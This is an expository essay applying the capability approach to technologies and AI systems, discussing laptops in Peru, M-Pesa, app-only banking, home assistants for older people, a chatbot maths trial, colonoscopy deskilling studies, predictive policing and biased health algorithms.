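The scores are fairly good evidence about children's ability to learn mathematics and reading, because few children would turn down a real chance to do better at school. Some children may still have gained something even though the average stayed flat. A few may have taught themselves to program, for example, which an arithmetic test wouldn't detect.

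The verdict also depends on the baseline. Compared with doing nothing, the laptops added a few abilities and took away little. But each laptop cost about $200, while Peru spent about $438 a year on each primary pupil. Pupils may have lost something compared with what the same money could have bought in teachers' time or training. Anyone judging the laptops should say which comparison they are using.

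### Mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa, which started in Kenya in 2007, lets people keep money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. Someone who wants to send cash gives it to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the sender's phone. The recipient withdraws the money from another agent. Before M-Pesa, a man working in Nairobi might have sent money home with a bus driver or taken it himself.

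The phone is a resource, but it would be of little use for this without the agents. CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* counts 110,000 of them, about 40 times the number of cash machines. The environment therefore changed most. A woman who already owned a phone could receive money within an hour from the day an agent opened in her village, though she had bought nothing and learned very little.

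Suri and Jack's *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* used the spread of M-Pesa agents to estimate the service's effects. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), they looked at households that gained agents nearby between 2008 and 2010 and followed their consumption over the next few years. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of Kenya's total, out of poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail. Households headed by women gained the most.

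Their earlier work suggests how this could happen. In a 2014 article, Jack and Suri found that when households suffered a setback such as an illness or a lost job, those without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7 per cent, while those with it didn't have to. Relatives could send help quickly from far away. People use this ability only in bad years, so a survey in a good year might miss it.

The main weakness of the 2016 study is that agents didn't set up at random. A shopkeeper is more likely to become an agent where trade is picking up, and households there might have prospered without M-Pesa. Suri and Jack have to assume that this doesn't explain their results once they allow for other differences between places.

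Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere made other objections in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019). They argue that Suri and Jack, in counting women who went into business, did not allow for small businesses that fail or existing traders who lose customers to new ones. They also think the study overlooked the debts people ran up by borrowing through their phones. In a summary, *The curious case of M-Pesa's miraculous poverty reduction powers* (2019), they complain that development agencies accepted the findings uncritically, as they had once accepted similar hopes for very small loans. ROAPE's *Another False Messiah* adds that Suri and Jack had extensive funding from the Gates Foundation and from FSD Kenya, a body that promotes financial services, which is a reason to check their work carefully but not evidence of a mistake.

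Lost customers are a bigger problem for the figure of 185,000 women than for the figure of 194,000 households. If one woman opens a stall and takes half her neighbour's trade, a count of stallholders includes the new stall but misses the neighbour's loss. But the neighbour's household probably lives near the same agents, so her loss would lower the average consumption that Suri and Jack measured. Debt is a more awkward problem for that measure, because a family that spends borrowed money consumes more today and may have to consume less later.

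Even if the poverty estimate is too high, M-Pesa almost certainly enlarged what most Kenyans could do. In 2007 hardly anyone could send a small sum across the country in minutes. By the time of these studies, 96 per cent of households used the service. Their use of it shows that they could send money, whereas measuring its effect on poverty requires an estimate of how they would have lived without it.

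### Where a technology belongs in the inventory

Philosophers and development researchers disagree about where technologies as different as a bicycle, a laptop and a network of agents fit in the capability approach. Many treat technology as a resource, like food or money. Johnstone, for instance, calls technological artefacts resources, but she also points out that refrigerated transport lets people eat a varied diet all year whether or not they own a refrigerator.

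Haenssgen and Ariana (2017), in *The place of technology in the Capability Approach*, think this view leaves something out. They accept that a technical object can be useful for its own properties. Fishermen in Sri Lanka without electricity bought television sets, presumably because owning one raised their standing. But a technical object also changes what people get out of other things, as a stove does with food, and in that role it resembles a conversion factor. They therefore propose technology as a further class of conversion factors, beside the individual, social and environmental ones. This class includes a whole society's know-how and equipment. Farmers in Punjab who were used to bullocks, for example, covered their tractors with blankets in winter, at the risk of overheating the engines.

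Oosterlaken (2011), in *Inserting Technology in the Relational Ontology of Sen's Capability Approach*, gives technology a more basic role. The philosophers Smith and Seward had described a capability as the outcome of a person's own capacities and position in society. Oosterlaken argues that technical artefacts should also count as a constituent of capabilities, alongside individuals and social structures. To understand their effect, she recommends "zooming in" on the details of a design and "zooming out" to the network around it. The details show why a hand-driven tricycle helps a disabled person in Ghana who can't ride a bicycle, while the wider view shows that the tricycle still needs a road and somebody who can repair it.

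Haenssgen and Ariana's own fieldwork is a good test of what difference the classification makes. They interviewed villagers in Rajasthan, India, and Gansu, China, about mobile phones and health care. A phone could change what a patient got from a doctor who was already there. One man in Gansu described how he rang the village doctor, explained his symptoms and asked him to come. Others got no such benefit. A man of 70 had a phone but didn't need it for this, because the doctor lived close by. A woman of 60 in Rajasthan knew only how to answer and end calls, so she could talk when her daughter rang but never called a doctor. People in one village without a signal went to the next village and borrowed phones to call an ambulance.

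A judge who listed phones only as resources could still record all this, with the woman's lack of skill under personal characteristics and the missing signal under the environment. But the judge might overlook that phones had also changed how doctors worked. A private doctor in Rajasthan had begun telling callers to come to the clinic, because the illness often turned out to be different from what he had expected. A village doctor in Gansu found it a burden to rush to people's homes whenever they rang. Someone without a phone may therefore walk to the clinic and find that the doctor has gone out to a patient who rang.

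The three components can cover everything the writers in this dispute want to include, so technology doesn't need a separate heading. Adding one would make it unclear whether a phone mast belongs there or with the roads, and somebody might count it twice. But the judge should still ask, as Haenssgen and Ariana do, how a technology alters the other entries, and should ask this about people who don't own the device as well as those who do.

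### When a service moves online

M-Pesa left the old ways of sending money in place, at least at first, and agents turned phone money back into notes and coins. In the earlier example of a bank that replaces its village branch with an app, the old way disappears. No law stops anyone in the village from paying a bill, so everyone's formal liberty is the same as before. What they are able to do depends on who they are:

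| Customer | With the branch | With only the app |
|---|---|---|
| Has a smartphone and uses it easily | Can pay in opening hours and talk to a clerk | Can pay at any hour, but not talk to a clerk |
| Has a smartphone but can't follow the app | The same | Can pay only with someone's help |
| Has no smartphone | The same | Has to travel to a branch in town |

Suppose Harold, who is 78, is the customer who can't follow the app. His eyesight, skills and income haven't changed since last year. His difficulty with small screens did not matter while the bank had a counter, just as the lack of a linen shirt did not matter to a Roman labourer. The bank changed his environment by removing the counter, and this made the difficulty an obstacle.

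Harold's granddaughter now pays his bills on his phone. In the bank's records, he appears as a customer who has switched to the app and never pays late, and a count of paid bills would show no change. But Harold now depends on her to pay, and she sees what he spends. If they quarrel or she moves away, he can pay only by going to town. His capability set has shrunk while the measured outcome has stayed the same. Test scores also stayed the same in the Peruvian schools, but there the pupils could do a few new things.

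A government survey gives some indication of how many people are in Harold's position. In Britain, people normally have to apply online for Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes. In the survey, which the Department for Work and Pensions published in 2018, 54 per cent of claimants had registered their claim online without help. The rest include people who could have managed alone but found it easier to ask a friend, and people who could not have registered without a volunteer at the library. The survey covered only claimants, so it missed anyone who gave up and never claimed. A judge would need to look for those people in places such as food banks and advice centres.

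Shops that stop taking cash cause the same problem more gradually. If one café accepts only cards, a customer with coins can go next door, but as more cafés do the same, the customer eventually has nowhere left to go. A study of any single café would find that it had limited the customer very little, so the judge has to consider all the shops within the customer's reach together, much as the council had to consider all sixty girls who wanted places at one school.

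Most customers may be better off with the app, but Harold is still worse off, and an average over all customers would hide his loss. Listing the components shows what could restore his ability to pay his bills. Somebody could teach him to use the app, which might work if his difficulty is unfamiliarity but won't if it is his eyesight. The bank could give him a device with a larger screen or let him pay by telephone. It could also send a clerk to the village hall one morning a week, so that he could pay as he did before, without asking his granddaughter.

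## Judging an AI system

An AI system can change all three components of an ability at once. Suppose Vera, who is 81 and lives alone, gets a home assistant that orders her groceries, reminds her to take her pills and phones people when she asks. The assistant is a new resource. If she leaves the meal planning to it for a year, she may get worse at planning meals, which is a change in her characteristics. Her environment may also change, because her son may visit less often now that he can see on his phone that she is up and about, and the grocer may stop taking orders by telephone.

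The steps for tracing how a bicycle or a laptop changes a person's capability set also work for an AI system, but they don't determine which changes are acceptable. London and Heidari propose tests of acceptability that cover any action by a person or an AI system that alters somebody's resources, characteristics or society. The tests therefore also protect people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whose CV a program rejects.

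### What a system must not take away

London and Heidari define Q* as the combinations in a person's capability set, Q, that leave the person above the threshold for every basic capability. Their minimum condition is that a system must not empty Q*. If Vera could live safely, eat properly and see other people before she got the assistant, she must still have at least one way to do all three together afterwards. If she couldn't do all three before, the system must at least not move her further from being able to.

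A system could remove nine out of ten decent lives and still meet this condition. London and Heidari therefore add a condition about the person's own life plan. Suppose that Vera cares about privacy and company, and that we can score her options out of ten:

| Option | Privacy | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and see friends | 8 | 6 |
| Move in with her son | 2 | 8 |
| Stay at home and see nobody | 8 | 2 |

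Vera has no reason to stay at home and see nobody, since seeing friends gives her more company and as much privacy. Her other two options are each better in one respect, so neither beats the other. London and Heidari call such options maximal. For each maximal option, an AI system must leave the person an option at least as good in every respect she cares about.

Now her son installs a camera that she can't switch off, and her privacy at home drops from 8 to 3. Vera is still safe, well fed and able to see her friends, so the camera meets the minimum condition. But she no longer has an option with at least 8 for privacy and 6 for company, so the camera violates the condition about life plans. If she could switch it off, she would still have her old option, and the camera would meet both conditions.

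London and Heidari warn against taking such crude ratings seriously. They keep the scores separate because a single total would let a gain in safety cancel out Vera's loss of privacy. The scores should also reflect her considered values rather than a passing wish. This condition is hard for a manufacturer to apply, because it may know what thousands of customers click on without knowing what any of them wants from life.

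A system can meet both conditions and still be useless. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only adds something trivial, such as starting a song without reaching for the phone. A meaningful benefit improves a person's access to basic capabilities or helps with her life plan. If the assistant let Vera video-call friends who had moved away, her company at home might rise to 8 while her privacy stayed at 8, which would be better than either of her maximal options. The same feature can matter much more to one person than to another. If Vera's hands shook too much to use a phone, a voice command might be her only way to call a doctor.

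Their formula for a weak benefit needs a small correction. It requires that every old option have a replacement at least as good, and that some new option be better than some old one. A device that changed nothing would meet both conditions if Vera already preferred one of her options to another. The formula for life plans avoids this problem because it compares new options only with the maximal ones.

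London and Heidari also let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, since someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of some capability whatever anyone does. But this could become an excuse for not helping people who could reach it. For example, a coach company might say that wheelchair users can't be expected to travel as much as other people, instead of fitting lifts.

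### Paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

London and Heidari describe five wrongs in which a person ends up living to suit someone else's aims instead of her own values. They illustrate paternalism, coercion and deception with an older adult whose child wants to monitor her at home, as Vera's son does.

Vera's son means well, but he puts her safety above her privacy, and she cares more about her privacy. This is paternalism, which London and Heidari think is sometimes justified. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a woman says goodbye to her friend on an underground platform and steps onto the wrong train. The friend may pull her off, because he knows where she wants to go, she hasn't noticed her mistake, he has no time to explain, and a tug on the arm does little harm. Vera's son has no such justification, because Vera knows that she might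 fall and has decided to accept the risk, and he had plenty of time to ask her. It would be different if Vera herself had set the assistant to cut off callers who ask for gift cards, because she knew how persuasive they can be.

Suppose Vera objects to the camera, and her son threatens to stop paying for her cleaner unless she accepts it. By London and Heidari's definition, he coerces her if he worsens her other options to get his way and has no right to do so. Whether he has that right is disputable, since he may never have owed her a cleaner. The formula can't be used to decide the question, because it only describes how her options change.

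If he tells her that the camera detects falls but doesn't mention that it records her conversations, he deceives her. London and Heidari count information as a resource, so withholding it limits what she can do, even though she can still refuse the camera. She can't deliberately choose a private life at home if she doesn't know which devices are recording her.

Exploitation serves someone else's material gain. London and Heidari's examples include software that locks people's files until they pay and web pages designed to steer users into choices they would otherwise avoid. Vera's assistant would exploit her if its maker had programmed it to order from whichever shop paid the highest commission.

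A case without lies or threats is harder to judge. Suppose the maker offers Vera the assistant free in return for recordings of her voice that are worth far more than the assistant, and she understands the offer and accepts. Her capability set has gained an option, so it is hard to see what she has lost. London and Heidari reply, following Nussbaum, that the basic capability of affiliation includes being treated as an equal, and that an unfair bargain puts her below the threshold for it. That answer depends on a judgement about fairness, which nobody could reach from a list of what Vera can do. Anyone judging the assistant therefore also has to record how the maker treated her, for the same reason Sen kept the process aspect of freedom separate.

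Domination is the broadest of the five. Somebody dominates Vera if they have enough power over her information or circumstances to get her to do what they want, whatever she values. London and Heidari give the example of a person who controls what a social media platform shows its users and can win them over to a political movement. If Vera gets all her news from the assistant, its maker has some of this power over her. As long as the maker never uses it, her options stay the same and both of London and Heidari's conditions are met. Pettit would still call her unfree, because she depends on the maker's restraint.

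### With the system and without it

London and Heidari model a person only at the time of the interaction and leave out how using a system now affects what she can do later. But they point out that once people rely on a system for something important, any fault in it puts them at risk. Anyone judging a system should therefore list what the person can do while it works and, separately, what she can do when it doesn't.

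What blind people can do with an AI system may differ greatly from what they can do without it. Bondi and colleagues mention systems that help people with impaired sight learn about their surroundings by answering questions about images. Suppose Omar, who is blind, photographs his post and asks his phone to describe it. He can then sort his letters alone at any hour, instead of waiting for a neighbour who would also see his bank statements. Relying on the system doesn't weaken a skill he would otherwise have, because he could not have learned to read print by sight.

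Omar can still lose other kinds of help. If the neighbour stops calling in, or manufacturers stop printing Braille on packets because they assume everyone has an app, he will be able to do less than before when his phone is broken. He also can't check the system's description against the picture. If the system reads medicine labels correctly 98 times in 100 and he checks two labels a day, he will get about 15 wrong answers a year. The same error rate would hardly matter for tins of soup. The judge could write "can identify tins alone, but needs a second check for medicines".

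An AI system's usefulness also depends on the language it uses. The 2019 project that Bondi and colleagues cite adapted such a system to Korean. For a blind person who speaks only Korean, an English description of a printed letter is no more useful than the letter itself. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that importing AI tools is not enough unless countries adapt them to local languages and institutions.

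To find out how much AI systems that describe images add to what blind people can do, researchers would have to record which tasks blind people complete alone, how long they would otherwise wait for help, and which wrong descriptions they act on, because accuracy on test photographs doesn't measure any of these.

### Mathematics pupils who practised with a chatbot

Mathematics, unlike sight, is a skill people acquire by practising, so help with the practice can hinder learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at a large secondary school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

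One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a version that, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, drew on teachers' advice and guided pupils with hints instead of giving them the answers. The remaining pupils had only their usual materials, such as textbooks. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with the pupils who had no AI:

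| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent more | 17 per cent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 per cent more | No different |

If the pupils without AI had averaged 60 marks on the test, those with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50. A school that looked only at the practice sessions would have thought its pupils were getting much better at mathematics.

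These pupils failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. That may be the more serious problem at fifteen, because next year's lessons will depend on that skill. But the trial covered only a few topics, and it doesn't show whether the pupils later caught up.

The hints seem to have prevented the harm, though they didn't improve pupils' test results. Other studies have found that AI can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), an experiment with 274 people, those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given none. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), researchers forbade an AI system to supply answers and concluded that it could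 help disadvantaged students manage their own learning. So the effect depends a good deal on whether the chatbot leaves pupils something to work out.

A more capable model would not necessarily improve learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines the results of many studies, reports no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4. Both models are old now, but a newer one that solves more of the homework also gives pupils more answers to copy.

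A teacher's use of a chatbot can affect a pupil who never opens one. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft study, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who worked on the study, suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson notes with very little input of their own, and that the results aren't good enough. If he is right, the pupil would have worse lessons even though her own skills and possessions were unchanged.

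### Doctors who search for growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues compared roughly the three months before the system arrived with the three months after:

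| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

Doctors working without AI found adenomas in about six fewer patients per hundred than they had before they started using it. They may have come to rely on the AI's marks and stopped looking so carefully.

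How much AI appears to help depends on the baseline. Doctors using AI found slightly fewer than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the last two rows would conclude that AI helped them find more. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors who served as the comparison had already become worse at working without it.

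The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period and 795 in the earlier one. Doctors may have been more rushed, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods, and adjusting for age and sex can't remove every difference. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the decline was in less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study and treats that evidence as an early signal.

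Norwegian doctors showed no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

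| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Nearly a year and a half of extra practice could also have hidden a loss of skill.

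Pedersen and colleagues think the results of the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss in unaided detection may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which fits this explanation less well because unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

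The results of the two studies are also more compatible than their headlines suggest. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a growth may have fallen by as much as 24 per cent or risen by as much as 12 per cent. In Poland, the plausible range for the odds of finding an adenoma was a fall of 11 to 47 per cent. A modest loss of skill that lowered the odds by 11 to 24 per cent would be consistent with both.

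A clinic has to weigh any such loss against what AI adds while it is on. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026), which covers 17,604 examinations, reports adenomas in 29.5 per cent of those with AI and 27.3 per cent without, but no improvement for advanced adenomas. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by two percentage points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off. The clinic would then have to use AI in more than three quarters of its examinations to find more adenomas overall.

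### When losing a skill makes someone less able

People who own washing machines have mostly forgotten how to wash sheets by hand, and few of them are less free as a result. Losing a skill narrows someone's capability set when she needs to do the task and the AI system she relies on is unavailable, unaffordable or wrong.

Suppose Nadia, who runs a small shop, used to write to foreign suppliers in English, slowly but adequately. An AI system has written her letters for three years, and she can no longer write them herself. A two-hour outage hardly matters to her because a letter can wait. But if a doctor relies on an AI system to find growths, the same outage in the middle of an examination could lead the doctor to miss one that could have been removed.

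If the fee rises from 20 to 200 a month, Nadia must pay it, find a cheaper service or lose her suppliers. Three years earlier she could have refused and written the letters herself, so the skill protected her even in months when she didn't use it. Now, like the tenant who could be evicted at a month's notice, she may give up other plans to keep some money aside in case the fee rises.

If the provider closes her account, the damage depends on how quickly she can replace the service. Another provider might take her on the same day, her niece might help, or she might recover her English in a few weeks. The judge could write "can write to suppliers for 20 a month, or without the system after two months' practice". This record is more useful than noting only that she can write to them.

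It also matters how many people have lost the skill. One doctor who can't work without AI can hand a patient to a colleague. If a whole generation of doctors has trained with AI, there may be nobody to take over during an outage and nobody to teach the skill again. People also need some skill to notice when the system is wrong. If Nadia can no longer read a letter properly, she can't tell whether it promises a supplier more than she meant to offer.

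### Predictive policing and the people it affects

In most of the examples so far, the person who gained one ability was also the person at risk of losing another. Bondi and colleagues discuss a case where these may be different people. Some police forces use AI to predict where crimes will happen and send more officers there. If robberies fall, residents can do things they were afraid to do before. But if the officers treat members of some groups worse than others, those people lose liberties, and liberties become more unequally distributed.

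Suppose a shopkeeper can now walk home after closing time with the day's takings, while a nineteen-year-old student whom officers have stopped four times this month gives up an evening class on the other side of the estate. Both have the same formal liberties as before. If most residents are like the shopkeeper, a survey will show that the average resident feels safer.

London and Heidari's conditions apply to each person separately, so the shopkeeper's gain does not make up for the student's loss. If the class was essential to his plans and he has no equally good alternative, the system fails. Applied strictly, this rule would also stop a council from moving officers out of a quiet district if one resident there had to give up the late walks she loved. London and Heidari acknowledge they haven't worked out whose interests should come first.

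Bondi and colleagues think the people affected should judge such trade-offs themselves. In their proposed method, researchers and their first partners look for everyone a project would affect, including people who are easily overlooked. Before deciding whether AI would help, they ask these people what they want to be able to do. The researchers compensate their partners for their time, let them end the project, and keep checking with them whether anyone is losing an ability they value. When some of Bondi's group held workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, health officials, charities and other experts pointed out needs that AI researchers alone would not have considered.

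Bondi and colleagues advise against settling disagreements by a simple vote, because most of a town might vote for a polluting factory by the river even though the few people who live beside it would suffer. They prefer discussion that looks for decisions everybody can reasonably accept, and mention vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme that uses an online platform to find common ground on new laws.

They acknowledge several difficulties. Finding the right people is hard, and so is deciding who may speak for them. The student may not want to attend a meeting with the police, and a youth worker who goes in his place may misjudge what he wants. The work can take months or years, while universities and conferences reward researchers for publishing quickly. Capabilities are also hard to measure. If people's values differ too much, as when a community accepts elephant hunting and the designers want to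 prevent it, the project may have to end. Ending it also has consequences, since without the policing system the shopkeeper may be robbed.

The method also depends on two principles that can conflict. Bondi and colleagues want each community to define what is good for it, but they also hold that nobody should lose basic entitlements for the benefit of others. If the residents voted to have the student stopped every day, the researchers would have to overrule them, and would need something like Nussbaum's thresholds in place before the discussion began.

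A research team can promise residents the power to stop a project, but a police force that has already bought a system may refuse to make that promise. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a framework for governments that adds a stage after the discussion, when officials make a decision and answer for it. This would prevent a deadlock and let the student know whom to blame, but it wouldn't guarantee him a fair decision.

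### Checking what the designers assumed

Designers can look for some of these problems before anyone uses their system. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) recommend asking what people need before they can benefit from the system, and how the design accounts for those needs.

A program widely used in American health care predicted which patients were at most risk. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick. The designers had used spending on health care as a sign of illness, but people who can't easily get to a doctor, or can't afford one, spend little however ill they are. The program predicted spending well for both groups, so testing those predictions would not have revealed the fault.

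Ratti and Graves propose an audit inside the company that builds a system:

1. The developers write down how they built it.
2. Software searches these documents for passages that bear on people's circumstances.
3. Ethicists or social scientists examine the passages and work out whom the design might exclude.
4. They discuss possible changes with the developers.

In one hypothetical case, a company uses health records to choose which patients with diabetes will receive nourishing meals. Auditors might notice that the company assumes every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients don't. They might ask whether a patient with no recent blood tests is careless about his health or has no transport to the clinic. They might also find that the developers left out scanned paper records because they were hard to process, although many of those records may come from poorer districts.

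This kind of audit can prevent harm that London and Heidari's conditions would only identify. But it is likely to miss assumptions that nobody wrote down, and the auditors work for the company whose product they judge. A homeless patient would spot the problem with the freezer at once, which is a good reason to combine the audit with the consultation that Bondi and colleagues recommend.

### Whose choice it is

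The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) titled its 2025 Human Development Report *A Matter of Choice*. UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* summarizes the report's argument that what AI does to people depends on human decisions, made through institutions, incentives and investment. This agrees with the evidence from the Turkish school, where two versions of a chatbot had quite different effects because people had designed them differently.

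Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, accepts that people decide what AI does but asks which people. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarizes his criticism of the UN report, which describes humanity as a "we" that chooses together. He argues that a worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a citizen under automated surveillance, often has no say in the choice.

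Grigera supports this with figures on who controls the technology. The UN report itself cites estimates that one company makes 92 per cent of the chips used to train AI and that three companies provide 67 per cent of cloud computing. He adds that fewer than twenty corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014. He also found that AI is the grammatical subject of a sentence about twice per page of the report. This is weaker evidence, because a report can be carelessly worded and still be right. The figures on chips and computing matter more, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms may have few other suppliers to choose from.

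He also objects to the report's frequent use of "augmentation" for AI that helps people instead of replacing them. An architect who tests designs with AI may gain more control over her work. A council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves machine-written ones may send more letters but have less say in what they contain. A count of letters would still record the officer as more capable. Grigera thinks the report's hope that AI will bring cancer screening to poor countries overlooks the shortage of scanners and of staff to run them, and the laptops in Peru failed for a similar reason.

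UNDP recognizes part of this problem. Its "AI Equity Gap" depends on who has access, whose needs come first and who can influence the outcome. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much choice people have while so few companies control the technology.

An assessor of a particular person's abilities can answer Grigera's question by treating other people's decisions about an AI system as part of that person's environment, even if a government made them on behalf of everyone. The assessor should record who made each decision, who could reverse it, and whether the person affected can challenge it. A dismissed worker who can appeal to a manager with the power to reinstate him has an option he would lack if he had received only an automated message.
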